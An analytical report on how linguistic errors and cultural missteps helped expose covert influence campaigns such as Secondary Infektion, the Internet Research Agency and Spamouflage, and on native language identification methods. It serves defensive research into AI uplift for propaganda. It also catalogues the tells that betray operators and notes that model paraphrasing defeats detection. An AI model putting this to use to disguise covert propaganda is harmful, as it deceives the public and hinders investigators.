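# Measuring whether language models remove the linguistic tells that exposed past influence campaigns

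## Influence operations, linguistic tells and the question of uplift

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Its operators usually write as invented personas, such as a retired bus driver in Ohio or a local news site with no real newsroom. If they grew up in another country speaking another language, their posts sometimes show small signs of it, like a dropped article or a reference that nobody in Ohio would make. Investigators have long used these signs as clues. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now correct or rewrite a post in seconds at almost no cost, and may be removing those clues.

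### Covert campaigns and how far they spread

Definitions of an influence operation differ on whether it must be secret. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein et al., 2023) defines such operations as "covert or deceptive efforts to influence the opinions of a target audience". *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment et al., 2026) requires only a coordinated set of activities that serves the influencer's goal, which would include an ordinary advertising campaign. The narrower definition fits this subject better because linguistic tells can expose only writers who hide who they are.

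Under that definition, the message may be true or false, and the operator may be foreign or domestic. In 2020, Facebook suspended fake personas linked to Brazilian lawmakers that were posting about Brazilian politics. Errors carried over from a foreign language would not have helped expose these operators, who were writing in their own. Such errors matter when the writer is an outsider, as at the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St Petersburg whose staff posed online as Black Americans and as conservative activists around the 2016 US presidential election. Platforms often remove such networks for "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", meaning accounts that work together while misrepresenting who they are. Between 2016 and early 2023, Meta and Twitter took down well over a hundred operations, according to Goldstein and colleagues, a count that excludes any that went undetected.

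It is much harder to establish whether an operation changed anyone's mind. In May 2016 the IRA secretly organised two opposing rallies in Houston. Fewer than a dozen people came to one and an estimated 60 to the other, and outsiders cannot know whether the organisers considered that a success. Nimmo (2020) concluded in *The Breakout Scale* that investigators of a live operation cannot measure changes of opinion and should instead track how far its content travels, for which he proposed a six-step scale.

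| Category | How far the content has spread | An example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, and only the community where it began | A Polish Twitter campaign in 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within hours |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms with no spread on any | "Spamouflage Dragon", a pro-Chinese network with hundreds of accounts whose posts drew reactions only from one another |
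| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before the press reported it |
| 4 | Mainstream media | A false story about Qatar and the World Cup, from an Iranian operation, that Reuters briefly reported |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent figures | WikiLeaks offering to host emails that Russian military intelligence had stolen from the Democratic National Committee |
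| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The resignation of the committee's chair after the release of those emails |

A rating describes an operation at one moment, and the IRA moved both up and down the scale between 2014 and 2019. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points out that the scale works for campaigns that seek to go viral but is limited for those that do not depend on wide exposure. Early discovery matters a good deal for campaigns that seek to go viral, because a persona that readers or platforms recognize as fake in its first week has little time to move up the scale.

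### Detection and attribution

Detection establishes that an account or text belongs to a covert operation. Attribution is the separate task of identifying who runs the operation, and it can be more or less specific. Smith and colleagues distinguish attribution only to a territory ("actors based in country X") from attribution to an organisation, an organisation acting for a government, or named individuals and the authority they worked under.

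A linguistic tell is any feature of a text that suggests its author is not who the account claims to be. Detection requires fairly little evidence. If an account claims to belong to a lifelong Ohioan, signs that the writer learned English late justify a closer look. Attribution requires more, because the investigator must work out the writer's first language, and even a correct answer only narrows the search to a population without identifying the writer's employer. Millions of native Russian speakers live outside Russia, and most people in Russia have nothing to do with influence operations.

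Professional frameworks give linguistic evidence a modest role for roughly this reason. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) sorts evidence into technical (domain ownership, internet addresses), behavioural (posting and sharing patterns) and contextual, which includes linguistic markers, political context and the question of who benefits. Smith and colleagues use the same three categories, also treat linguistic markers as contextual, and describe contextual analysis as more interpretive than technical analysis. Microsoft also warns of "false flag" efforts, in which one country designs a persona to look like another country's work, and a few planted errors would be an easy way to do that. Analysts therefore state attributions with low, moderate or high confidence, and even a high-confidence attribution can be wrong.

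Some investigations begin with a lead that has nothing to do with language. *IRA Again* (Nimmo, François and colleagues, 2020) reports that Facebook found a network of 13 accounts and two pages in 2020 after a tip from US law enforcement. Nimmo has also had to defend himself against the charge of relying on grammar. A headline from the Russian state outlet RT claimed he had said that grammar mistakes mark a person as a paid Kremlin troll. The American broadcaster VOA replied that his main point had been the combination of factors.

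### Why a second language leaves traces

A writer's first language (L1) is the one they grew up with. A second language (L2), as used here, is one they learned later and are writing in. Habits from the first language carry over into the second and become noticeable where the two languages differ. The writer may leave out something the first language never required, or produce a phrase that makes sense only in the first language.

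Suppose that someone raised in Russia is writing as the retired bus driver in Ohio, a few days before an American election:

> Government is hanging noodles on our ears again, so this Sunday everybody in Ohio must go and vote them out.

The sentence, invented for illustration, contains three mistakes. It omits "the" before "government" because Russian has no articles. "Hanging noodles on our ears" is a literal translation of a Russian idiom for deceiving someone. The sentence also puts the election on a Sunday, when Russians vote, although American general elections fall on a Tuesday.

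The missing article and the noodles idiom are first-language traces, which are errors, word choices or habits of phrasing that a writer carries from a first language into a second. The Sunday election is a cultural misstep, which is a wrong reference, idiom, custom or assumption that a real member of the claimed community would be unlikely to produce. A proofreader could restore the article and replace the idiom with "lying to us", but the sentence would still have Ohio voting on Sunday instead of Tuesday.

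Linguists have argued since at least the 1950s over how far a first language predicts a learner's mistakes. Berzak, Reichart and Katz (2016), in *Contrastive Analysis with Predictive Power*, tested this on 1,228 English exam essays by native speakers of 14 languages. For 16 of the 20 most frequent types of grammatical error, the type's share of a writer's errors varied with the writer's first language. Missing articles and other determiners depended on it most, with significant differences between 57 of the 91 possible pairs of languages. The main cause was a first language without determiners. In *A mixed-methods national study investigating key challenges in learning English*, one Chinese student likewise reported that articles often go missing because Chinese generally doesn't require them.

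These are differences in frequency, however, so a single error is limited evidence of a writer's first language. A missing "the" fits a Chinese, Japanese or Polish writer as well as it fits a Russian one. Some errors are even weaker evidence. DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* (2018), which examined suspected Russian accounts on Instagram, highlighted "have a courage" as a characteristic language error. Yet the unnecessary determiner is one of the four error types for which Berzak and colleagues found no significant dependence on first language. On that evidence, the phrase was a fair reason to doubt that a native speaker wrote the post, but only weak evidence of Russian origin.

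Other traces are more specific, because they copy something that exists in one language and not in most others. *RILEC* (2026), a collection of Russian speakers' errors in English, sorts them by mechanism:

- copied expressions, such as "for every of us", which follows the Russian phrase word for word;
- wrong synonyms, where one Russian word covers two English ones and the writer picks the wrong one, as in a train that "overcame" a distance instead of covering it;
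- tenses that follow Russian usage, such as the present tense for a figure from 1999;
- Russian words in Latin letters, such as "cassa" for a cashier;
- grammatical forms carried across, such as "$5 billions".

Error-free text can still carry traces of the writer's first language. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that in very fluent writing, the first language shows up more in stylistic preferences and ways of building an argument than in bad grammar. Native language identification (NLI), the task of inferring a writer's first language from text in a second, can draw on both. A tool may therefore produce correct English without removing first-language traces. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (Uluslu, Gales and colleagues, 2026) found that correcting a text's errors and paraphrasing it differ in this way.

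Cultural missteps come from gaps in the writer's knowledge of a place, so they can occur separately from grammatical errors. An immigrant who has lived in Ohio for thirty years may drop articles but know exactly when election day is, while a Londoner posing as an Ohioan would use articles correctly and might still get many local details wrong. Goldstein and colleagues describe operations that were exposed because a persona used slang that did not quite fit the community it was supposed to belong to.

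A few tells belong to neither group. The same authors mention accounts that typed a backtick where an English speaker would type an apostrophe. In DFRLab's *Anti-Taiwan influence operation shows shift in tactics* (2023), the Taiwanese researcher Puma Shen lists sloppy conversion from mainland China's simplified characters to Taiwan's traditional ones among the signs of an outsourced Chinese operation. There the script gave the text away, even though writer and reader may well share a first language.

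### Uplift: better than what?

Uplift is how much better an actor does with a model than with the best tools available without it. Even if a model can turn the noodle sentence into good English, we need that comparison before concluding that it has made covert propaganda harder to catch.

The word has no settled use in AI research. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from access to AI, that the British government's AI institute reserves it for help to people with harmful aims, and that OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. The stricter sense comes from Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, who count only the gain "beyond what conventional tools already enable" and express it as a ratio:

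U = performance with the model ÷ performance without it

A value of 1 means the model added nothing. The people in the "without" condition keep their search engines and other ordinary resources, since taking those away would exaggerate the model's effect. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) makes a similar comparison, which it calls marginal risk, and lists influence operations among the misuses the comparison should cover.

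Well before language models, influence operators could avoid bad English by hiring native speakers, using a grammar checker, or not writing at all. The operators behind 50 Instagram accounts that Facebook removed in October 2019 mostly avoided writing. *The IRACopyPasta Campaign* (François, Nimmo and Eib, 2019) describes posts made of memes without text, screenshots of real Americans' tweets, and paragraphs lifted from websites and rearranged. This left little room for mistakes, though some of the few original sentences still contained errors ("What the future for their children will be?"). The drawback was that the accounts had little personality of their own, more than half had fewer than 5,000 followers, and their copies typically drew a tiny fraction of the likes that the originals had. Secondary Infektion, another operation from Russia, hid its traces so thoroughly that almost none of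 its stories caught on.

A model's measured benefit depends on what it is compared with. In a made-up example, language exposes 40 of every 100 accounts when operators write unaided, 15 when they copy material and hire writers, and 10 when they use a model. If performance is the number of accounts that language does not expose, the model multiplies it by 1.5 compared with writing unaided (90 ÷ 60), but by only about 1.06 compared with copying and hiring (90 ÷ 85). The choice of outcome also matters, because the same step from 15 to 10 cuts exposures by a third, which an investigator would notice. An operator who used to copy memes out of caution may also gain the freedom to write original posts and build a following with them. Neither figure measures that gain, which would appear as a larger audience with no change in the number of errors.

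Saying that a model writes fluent English therefore describes only the text. It leaves out both the chance of exposure and what the operator could have done without the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns of a related problem, in which AI raises a score through superficial fluency without improving the ability the score is supposed to measure. An evaluation that graded the bus driver's post for grammar would give the corrected version full marks, even though the detail about Sunday is still there.

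Goldstein and colleagues predicted in 2023 that models would improve the messages of propagandists who lack linguistic or cultural knowledge of their targets, and would make operations harder to discover. They called the exercise inherently speculative. Testing the prediction requires knowing how much linguistic tells contributed to past exposures, how many of those tells a model removes that copying text, hiring fluent writers and older software did not already remove, and what still exposes an operation when its English is free of them. The past exposures have to come first, because if investigators seldom depended on bad English, a model that removed every trace of it would have hindered them little.

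## How language errors and cultural missteps figured in past exposures

In the best-documented cases from before language models, investigators usually found the accounts through something other than bad English and cited the language errors later. The errors added more to the argument in some cases than in others, so it helps to ask four questions about each case: what provided the first lead, which tells investigators found, what they used those tells to prove, and what other evidence supported the attribution.

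### Secondary Infektion

Several teams examined the Russian operation Secondary Infektion and published the errors they found. The operation planted false stories online from January 2014 until at least early 2020. Nimmo, François and colleagues, in *Exposing Secondary Infektion* (2020), counted at least 2,500 pieces of content in seven languages on more than 300 platforms. A typical story used a forged letter or screenshot to set Western countries against each other or against Ukraine.

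Facebook made the first discovery, and on 6 May 2019 it removed 16 accounts, four pages and one Instagram account. In *Removing More Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Russia*, Gleicher (2019) wrote that the company had found them through its own continuing investigations of suspected Russian networks and removed them for coordinated inauthentic behaviour. He does not mention language errors, and Nimmo and colleagues describe the signals behind Facebook's attribution as technical.

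Shortly before the removal, Facebook gave the account names to the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. *Operation “Secondary Infektion”* (Aleksejeva, Andriukaitis and colleagues, 2019) describes how the lab worked outwards from those names. Its researchers took a story that one of the accounts had shared, searched for its headline or image elsewhere, and checked who had posted the copies. They repeatedly found accounts that had been created the same day, had published one article and were never used again. These "burner" accounts protected the operators because each left little to connect it to the next, but the pattern was distinctive enough to become one of the lab's most common clues. The search eventually covered more than 30 platforms.

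The articles also contained many errors typical of Russian speakers:

- Articles. Nimmo and colleagues quote "first the Europe, then the world", and Aleksejeva and colleagues quote "Current situation is jeopardizing our joint action". A writer whose first language has no articles has to guess, and may add one where English has none as easily as leave one out.
- Questions. "Why the Democrats collude with Ukraine?" keeps the word order of a statement, as a Russian question can. English needs a "do" before the subject.
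- Possessives. Russian marks the owner with a case ending and usually puts it after the thing owned, so "Germany's new citizens" comes out as "new citizens of-Germany". In English, "Germany's" takes the place where "the" would go, ahead of any number. That is why "3.15 million Germany's new citizens" sounds wrong and "Germany's 3.15 million new citizens" does not.
- Idioms. "There is a shard of truth in every joke" translates a Russian saying almost word for word. An English speaker might say that many a true word is spoken in jest.

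Neither team based its attribution on these errors. Aleksejeva and colleagues, who had no access to Facebook's internal data, used them to corroborate Facebook's existing conclusion. A year later, Nimmo and colleagues called them "wholly insufficient for attribution alone". They noted that the Internet Research Agency's writers had made the same mistakes, although the two operations worked very differently. The errors could therefore suggest that the writers were Russian speakers, but not which Russian organisation they worked for.

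Comparing errors across the operation's languages gives better evidence than any single mistake, such as a missing article. Graphika's *The Techniques*, part of the same investigation by the network-analysis company where Nimmo then worked, reports that the writing contained non-native errors in every language except Russian, yet was too fluent to be machine translation. Graphika took this as a sign of resources, since the operation needed people who could write in at least seven languages. The pattern also helps identify the writers' first language, because a team that makes mistakes in English, German, French, Spanish and Ukrainian but none in Russian very probably consists of Russian speakers.

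Timing and subject matter did more to support the attribution to Russia. The operation began with attacks in Russian on the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, shifted to Ukraine as Russia annexed Crimea, and began attacking Turkey about a week after Turkish forces shot down a Russian jet in November 2015. Graphika's *Early Experiments with Personas* adds that several accounts posing as Europeans and Americans tweeted mainly on weekdays, at hours consistent with an office shift in Moscow. This evidence and Facebook's technical signals allowed investigators to trace the operation to Russia, but when Graphika published its findings in 2020, nobody had publicly identified the organisation responsible.

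Language errors were stronger evidence against the operation's forgeries, because investigators only had to show that the supposed author had not written them. One letter supposedly from Spain's foreign minister, Josep Borrell, misspelt his surname. Another, supposedly from the head of Sweden's defence research agency, Jan-Olof Lind, bore the name "Lindt". Natalia Jaresko, then Ukraine's finance minister, found a forged letter in her own name and publicly criticised its English. Investigators could usually check a forgery in another way too. For a tweet supposedly by the US senator Marco Rubio, Aleksejeva and colleagues searched his account and an archive of politicians' deleted tweets and found no trace of it. Rubio later said that the image was a fake.

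Secondary Infektion's strangest cultural misstep was on a website called the Black Defense Foundation, which appeared in 2015. Its authors posed as African American activists and called the United States "Our country", but gave their address as 28 Calle Jose Marti, Havana. Their English was also odd, with one article describing an idea as "still alive at Afro-Americans' head". The address and the phrasing were good reasons to doubt the authors, but didn't show who they were. Graphika linked the site to the operation, with moderate confidence, because several of the operation's known personas had shared, translated or expanded posts that almost nobody else had noticed.

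Errors also helped researchers connect new material to the operation. In October 2019 a Reddit user called Gregoratior posted genuine documents from trade talks between the United States and Britain. They attracted little attention until the Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn, presented them during the British election campaign. Press Herald reported that Gregoratior had made grammatical errors similar to Secondary Infektion's. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Leak of papers before UK election raises ‘spectre of foreign influence’* (2019) reports that researchers also saw similarities in the choice of websites and the Twitter activity.

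Nimmo (2019), in *UK Trade Leaks*, judged the match too close for coincidence but still inconclusive, because someone might have been imitating the earlier operation. DFRLab had published examples of that operation's errors in June 2019, so an imitator could have copied them. Reddit, which could examine its own records, then named 61 accounts that it tied to the campaign.

Those accounts became leads themselves. Nimmo (2019), in *UK Trade Leaks and Secondary Infektion*, traced 44 stories from them. One account, u/McDownes, had a Scottish surname and wrote of "the very Kiev's authorities", which makes the same possessive mistake as the sentence about Germany. It posted its only comment, about Ukrainian corruption, 70 seconds after it was created. Few honest users behave that way, though many misuse possessives.

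### The Internet Research Agency

Journalists and a former employee had exposed the agency well before the 2016 election, and they did not need to analyse its English to do so. DFRLab's *The Russians Who Exposed Russia's Trolls* credits Russian journalists with revealing the agency's existence in 2013. According to GIJN, an international network of investigative journalists, a post on the Russian social network VK led reporters to the agency within weeks of its creation. In 2015 a former employee, Lyudmila Savchuk, told RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, that hundreds of people worked there around the clock.

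Its American campaign became widely known in September 2017, when Facebook announced that it had found 470 fake accounts run from Russia. Meduza's *Facebook declares war on Russia’s ‘troll factory’* (2017) reported that the accounts had bought 3,000 advertisements. The US Department of Justice's indictment of February 2018, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, identifies managers and the people who ran particular personas, and describes a monthly budget of more than 73 million roubles that passed through about fourteen bank accounts. Prosecutors with this kind of evidence did not need language errors to make their case.

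There was nevertheless plenty of bad grammar. IELR Blog (2018) quotes an advertisement from the indictment that begins "Hillary is a Satan". DFRLab searched NBC News's archive of more than 200,000 recovered tweets from known agency accounts and found "America will burn in flames of a shame" and "Why our government doesn't send us some help?!" In a video from a 2014 hoax about a chemical leak, a man shouts at his television, "Now I wonder, what do you watching, guys?"

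DFRLab already knew that these accounts were Russian when it collected the examples. Striking sentences picked from 200,000 tweets show that the errors occurred, but not how often they occurred or how often ordinary Americans make similar ones. Without both figures, nobody can work out how many innocent accounts a search for such errors would flag. DFRLab treated the errors as a reason to investigate further and warned that people could fake them.

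The evidence DFRLab published for its own best example of an identification includes no language errors. In December 2017 the lab flagged @IamJohnSmith, a Twitter account that supposedly belonged to a Londoner and had attacked a British MP for saying that Russia had a history of election interference. DFRLab pointed to about 37 posts a day, repeated links to the Russian state outlet RT, favourite Kremlin themes such as Nazis in Ukraine, and exchanges with confirmed agency accounts. It concluded that the account was probably a Russian troll, though it had no confirmation from inside the agency.

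Boyd, Spangher and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing the Internet Research Agency’s Social Media Operations*, made the comparison with ordinary users that a list of quotations cannot provide. They took 969 agency accounts and 1,078 ordinary English-language accounts from the same period, discarded retweets and posts with links, and recorded patterns of up to three grammatical categories in the remaining text. They then applied a technique called unmasking:

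1. A classifier learns to tell the two groups apart.
2. The researchers remove the differences that helped it most.
3. The classifier tries again, and the process repeats.

If both groups come from the same population, accuracy should soon fall to 50%, the same as guessing. When the team compared random subsets of the ordinary accounts with one another, accuracy stayed at about that level. The agency's accounts remained distinguishable throughout.

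Boyd and colleagues took this as a sign that the writers were not native speakers, though they wrote that further analysis could better confirm transfer from Russian. Their follow-up analysis suggests another explanation for at least part of the gap. Interjections, a category that included emoji, were among the features that differed most, at about 4% of the ordinary accounts' text and under 1% of the agency's. Someone posing as a local news outlet or a political activist would probably use fewer emoji than a random Twitter user, whatever their first language. A fairer comparison would have set the agency's accounts against genuine American activists and news feeds.

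The same study found simpler clues to the accounts' origin that correcting the language would not have removed. Staff paid for a substantial share of the Facebook advertisements in roubles and launched most of them between 9am and 6pm Moscow time. Twitter activity was also concentrated in those hours, even though the indictment describes day and night shifts meant to match American time zones.

### Alice Donovan, Spamouflage and a Western operation

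Russian military intelligence, the GRU, also ran fake personas. DFRLab describes its operation as separate from the agency's and says it combined hackers, fake social media accounts and invented journalists. One of these journalists, "Alice Donovan", began offering articles to American political websites in 2016. In December 2017 the Washington Post reported that the FBI had been tracking the persona as a suspected Russian operative. Editors at CounterPunch, one of the sites that had published the articles, then checked them and found extensive plagiarism. In July 2018 an indictment of GRU officers officially attributed the persona to them, stating that they had used the Donovan account to create a Facebook page for DCLeaks, a site that released stolen emails.

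*What Translation Troubles Can Tell Us About Russian Information Warfare* (Cheravitch, 2019) refers to the "awkward grammar" of Donovan's work, which several editors had published anyway. An editor can explain an awkward sentence from an unknown freelancer in many innocent ways, including inexperience.

Cheravitch also mentions Guccifer 2.0, the persona that claimed responsibility for hacking the Democratic National Committee. The persona said it was Romanian, but its Romanian was poor. This tell was unusually powerful because a few questions can test a claim to be a native speaker of a particular language. Awkward English from a supposed American is weaker evidence, since millions of Americans grew up speaking another language.

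Cheravitch writes that linguistic mistakes helped tip off DFRLab researchers to an influence effort attributed to Russian military intelligence, but he does not name the effort. If he meant Secondary Infektion, the lab gives a different account, in which its search started from names that Facebook supplied. If he meant another operation, it is an exception to the pattern in the cases here, though the mistakes were still only part of the tip.

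Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network, was exposed through its repetition. Graphika first described it in September 2019, when its accounts were posting political videos about topics such as the Hong Kong protests among large quantities of unrelated spam. Much of this material was in Chinese, so second-language mistakes could reveal little. Graphika had already been following the network for months when it noted language errors and awkward automated voice-overs in the English videos the network began producing in 2020. In 2023 Meta linked Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement, after finding that operators in different parts of China appeared to receive their internet access and instructions centrally.

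Covert operations run from the West have come to light in a similar way. In *Unheard Voice* (2022), Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory analysed accounts that had promoted pro-Western messages in the Middle East and Central Asia. Twitter had removed some of the accounts for platform manipulation and spam, and Meta had removed others for coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Neither company cited language as a reason. Twitter listed the United States and Britain as the presumptive countries of origin, and Meta later linked the network to people associated with the US military.

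### How operators reduced the tells before language models

Operators knew that their language could expose them, and the most direct remedy was to hire better writers. The Moscow Times' *Kremlin troll factory methods and figures revealed*, which draws on an investigation by the Russian outlet RBC, describes a March 2015 advertisement for night-shift "internet operators". The job required fluent English and creative writing ability and paid 40,000 to 50,000 roubles a month, then about $700 to $870. A former employee told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the Fairmont Sentinel (2018), that he had failed the language exam for the agency's Facebook desk.

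The agency also tried to avoid cultural missteps. According to the US Department of Justice, managers circulated lists of American holidays so that staff could post appropriately. Two employees toured nine states in June 2014 to gather intelligence. Others posed online as Americans, and a real Texas activist told them to concentrate on "purple states like Colorado, Virginia & Florida". Staff then used "purple states" in their own planning.

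But good writers were hard to keep. Cheravitch notes that educated Russians with foreign languages could earn more in the private sector. He cites a vacancy in a military psychological warfare unit that asked for English and paid well below the regional average. The agency's "American department" had 80 to 90 people at its peak in 2016, so it could hardly have relied on the few Russians who could consistently pass as American.

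Copying text spared operators from writing their own, and the Instagram accounts described in *The IRACopyPasta Campaign* relied on it heavily. Secondary Infektion's operators copied more carefully for three Facebook accounts that impersonated real people connected with parliamentary work in Britain and the EU. Aleksejeva and colleagues found that each account took its photograph and its remarks about sport and restaurants from the real person's profile. These remarks were bound to sound authentic, but anyone who finds the originals can show that the account is an impostor.

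Some operators paid other people to write. In 2020 people associated with the Internet Research Agency ran Peace Data, a website that presented itself as an independent news outlet. Posing as fictitious editors, they recruited real freelance journalists, who did not know whom they were working for. A freelancer who grew up in the target country brings native grammar, idiom and local knowledge. *IRA Again* describes the accounts associated with the site, which were exposed by a law-enforcement tip that good English could not have prevented.

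Another group associated with the agency outsourced its work to Ghana, where English is the official language. Staff of a supposed human rights organisation there posed as Americans and posted about racism and police violence. Facebook and Twitter removed the accounts in March 2020, after investigations that also involved CNN and researchers at Clemson University. Some workers apparently did not know the project served Russian interests. Facebook based its attribution on links to the Ghanaian organisation and to people involved in the agency's earlier activity.

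Hiring outsiders therefore reduced the risk of language errors but added the risk that the people hired would expose the campaign. Freelancers and contractors have emails and payment records, and they can talk to reporters, as some of Peace Data's writers later did. With a language model, an operator doesn't have to recruit these writers, which may help as much as the better sentences the model produces.

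### The cases compared

The table sets out the four questions for each case.

| Operation | First lead | Tells | What the tells helped to prove | What carried the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary Infektion | Facebook's internal investigation | Russian-type errors; misspelt officials' names; a Havana address for an "American" group | That documents were forged; that new posts might belong to the operation; that the writers probably spoke Russian | Facebook's technical signals, supported by timing and topics |
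| Internet Research Agency, 2016 campaign | Journalists found the organisation; Facebook later found its accounts and advertisements | Missing or extra articles, statement order in questions | That some accounts deserved a closer look | Named staff, finances and platform records |
| "Alice Donovan" | FBI tracking; its original trigger is not public | Awkward grammar | Little, since editors had published the articles | The 2018 indictment of GRU officers |
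| Spamouflage | Repetitive spam across platforms | Errors in English videos from 2020 | That the videos were clumsy work, on a network already under observation | Meta's evidence of central direction |
| Western operation in *Unheard Voice* | Platform investigations | None in the companies' stated grounds | Nothing | Platform data |
| Copied Instagram posts, 2019 | Facebook's investigation | A few errors in original sentences | Supporting evidence at most | Links to earlier agency activity |
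| Peace Data | A tip from US law enforcement | Few in the freelancers' articles, as one would expect | Nothing in the first lead | Links to people from the agency |
| Ghana | Work by journalists, researchers and platforms | No decisive error | Nothing decisive | Links to the local organisation and to people from the agency |

Judging by this record, language was a minor part of most attributions. It mattered more to outside researchers than to platforms, because outsiders cannot see login records or payment details and must rely on public evidence. Removing the linguistic tells would therefore probably have hindered DFRLab and Graphika more than Facebook.

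However, the record includes only exposed operations, so it is a poor guide to how much bad writing contributed to exposure. Suppose investigators have exposed 80 operations, 60 with obvious language errors and 20 without. If there were 100 operations of each kind, investigators caught 60% of those with errors but only 20% of the fluent ones, and good writing would have been excellent protection. If there were 150 operations with errors and 50 fluent ones, investigators caught 40% of each, and good writing would have made no difference. The record would show the same 80 cases either way. These figures are invented, but the real record has the same gap because nobody knows how many operations escaped detection.

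A similar problem arises within a single case. Nimmo and colleagues deliberately limited their collection to Secondary Infektion posts that shared a strong set of features, including "the same linguistic idiosyncrasies". This was a sensible way to avoid blaming innocent writers, but it also made fluent articles by the same operators less likely to enter the collection, so it cannot be used to estimate how often they wrote well.

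Published reports may also misrepresent how much language errors contributed to an exposure. Platforms have reason to keep their technical signals private, because revealing them helps the next operator avoid them, while a phrase like "Hillary is a Satan" is already public and easy to quote. Reports can therefore make language look more important than it was in the investigation. They can also understate its role, since an analyst may first notice an account because a sentence sounds wrong, then find better evidence and publish only that.

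The least biased evidence comes from operations exposed for reasons unrelated to writing, such as a police tip or a journalist's visit, because fluent English would not have prevented their exposure. Counting the errors in every post from these operations, and in posts by comparable genuine users, would show how many of the accounts an investigator could have found by language alone.

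## Inferring a writer's first language: methods, accuracy and false accusations

Counting errors by hand in every post would be slow, and a reader who already suspects an account may find errors because they expect them. Software can perform a related task, guessing the writer's first language, which is known as native language identification (NLI). *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* dates the first treatment of NLI as a text-classification problem to 2005. On student essays, the best systems now pick the right language from a short list more than nine times in ten. They are less reliable on short social media posts, and if a platform ran even a very accurate test on everyone, most of the people it flagged would be innocent.

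### How a classifier learns

The standard collection of texts is TOEFL11. *ETS Corpus of Non-Native Written English* (Blanchard, 2014) describes it as 12,100 essays written for an international test of academic English, with 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 other languages. The essays average 348 words. All the groups wrote on the same eight topics, which makes it harder for software to identify a writer's first language from the choice of topic instead of the way they write.

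Russian is not among the 11 languages, which is a problem for studying Russian operations. *Leveraging Open-Source Large Language Models for Native Language Identification* (Ng and Markov, 2024) also uses a smaller set of 770 essays covering seven first languages, including Russian. Neither set includes Persian, so these benchmarks offer little guidance on operations from Iran.

A traditional system works in four steps:

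1. Researchers collect texts by writers whose first language they know.
2. A program turns each text into a list of counts, or features. These include particular misspellings, short sequences of words or letters, and sequences of word classes such as "verb, noun".
3. A classifier learns a weight for each feature in each language. A feature gets a high weight for Spanish if it is common in essays by Spanish speakers and rare in the others.
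4. The researchers run the classifier on essays it has not seen and count the correct answers.

To classify a new text, the program multiplies each count by its weight, adds up the results for each language and picks the language with the highest total. Suppose "related with" has a weight of 2 for Spanish and 0 for Chinese. Suppose also that a verb followed directly by a singular noun, often a sign of a missing article, has weights of −0.5 and 1.5. A text with one "related with" and two of the verb-noun sequences scores 1 for Spanish and 3 for Chinese, so the program picks Chinese. These weights are invented, and a real system uses thousands of them.

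One such classifier reached 86.8% accuracy on TOEFL11, where random guessing would score 9.1%. The mistakes tend to involve languages from the same region. Systems often confuse Hindi with Telugu, perhaps because speakers of both learn the English taught in India, and they also mix up Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Telling Russian speakers from Ukrainian speakers would probably be difficult for similar reasons, and an investigator may need to make that distinction.

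### Language models as classifiers

Large language models made the training step optional. Zhang and Salle (2023), in *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 each essay with the list of 11 languages and asked it to choose one. It chose correctly 91.7% of the time without training on labelled essays for the task. The older GPT-3.5 scored 74%, partly because it initially classified 12% of the essays as written by native English speakers.

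GPT-4 could also generate explanations for its choices. It cited "related with reality" as typical of Spanish speakers, because Spanish uses *con* ("with") where English uses "to", and "descuss" as typical of Arabic speakers. Many of the explanations were reasonable, but Zhang and Salle found that some were made up.

They then removed the list and let GPT-4 name any language. Accuracy fell to 86.7%, and the model answered "Russian" for seven of the 1,100 essays. All seven answers were wrong, since the collection contains no Russian speakers. Five of the writers were Turkish speakers. These errors were rare, but they would have given an investigator looking for Russian operators seven false leads.

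The highest scores so far come from a method that does not ask the model for an answer at all. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, used the fact that a language model assigns a probability to each next word of a text. They placed a sentence before each essay stating that an English learner with a certain first language had written it, and measured how probable the model found the essay. They repeated this for each candidate language L and added up the results:

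score(L) = log p(word 1 | L) + log p(word 2 | L, word 1) + …

The method picks the language with the highest score. If the model gives a missing article a higher probability after "Chinese" than after "German", the missing article raises the Chinese score relative to the German one. With Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, the method reached 96.0% accuracy on TOEFL11 essays by speakers of nine languages and 92.0% on shorter essays from a website for English learners. The shorter essays are better evidence because they were not public when Meta released the model, whereas Llama's training data may have included TOEFL11.

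Subtracting one language's score from another's gives an approximate log-likelihood ratio, the measure forensic scientists use to compare two hypotheses. It expresses how many times more probable the text is if the writer grew up speaking, say, Turkish instead of Italian. The ratio covers only the languages the investigator included. Every candidate in this experiment was an English learner, so the method could not conclude that a writer was a native English speaker.

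Results are less certain when the writers are fluent or the dataset is small. In *Tracing L1 Interference in English Learner Writing Using a Longitudinal Corpus*, Acharya, Liebl and colleagues (2025) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o could identify the first language of international master's students (Arabic, Chinese or Vietnamese) from their coursework. It scored 66% with only a prompt and 97% after further training on such texts. But 35 of the 53 test texts were by Arabic speakers, so answering "Arabic" every time would also have scored 66%. Only four students in the collection spoke Vietnamese, so the trained model may partly have learned to recognise individual students.

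All these figures are for text that no model has rewritten. In a separate study by Uluslu and colleagues, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 28.7% after a model paraphrased the essays.

### From essays to Reddit comments

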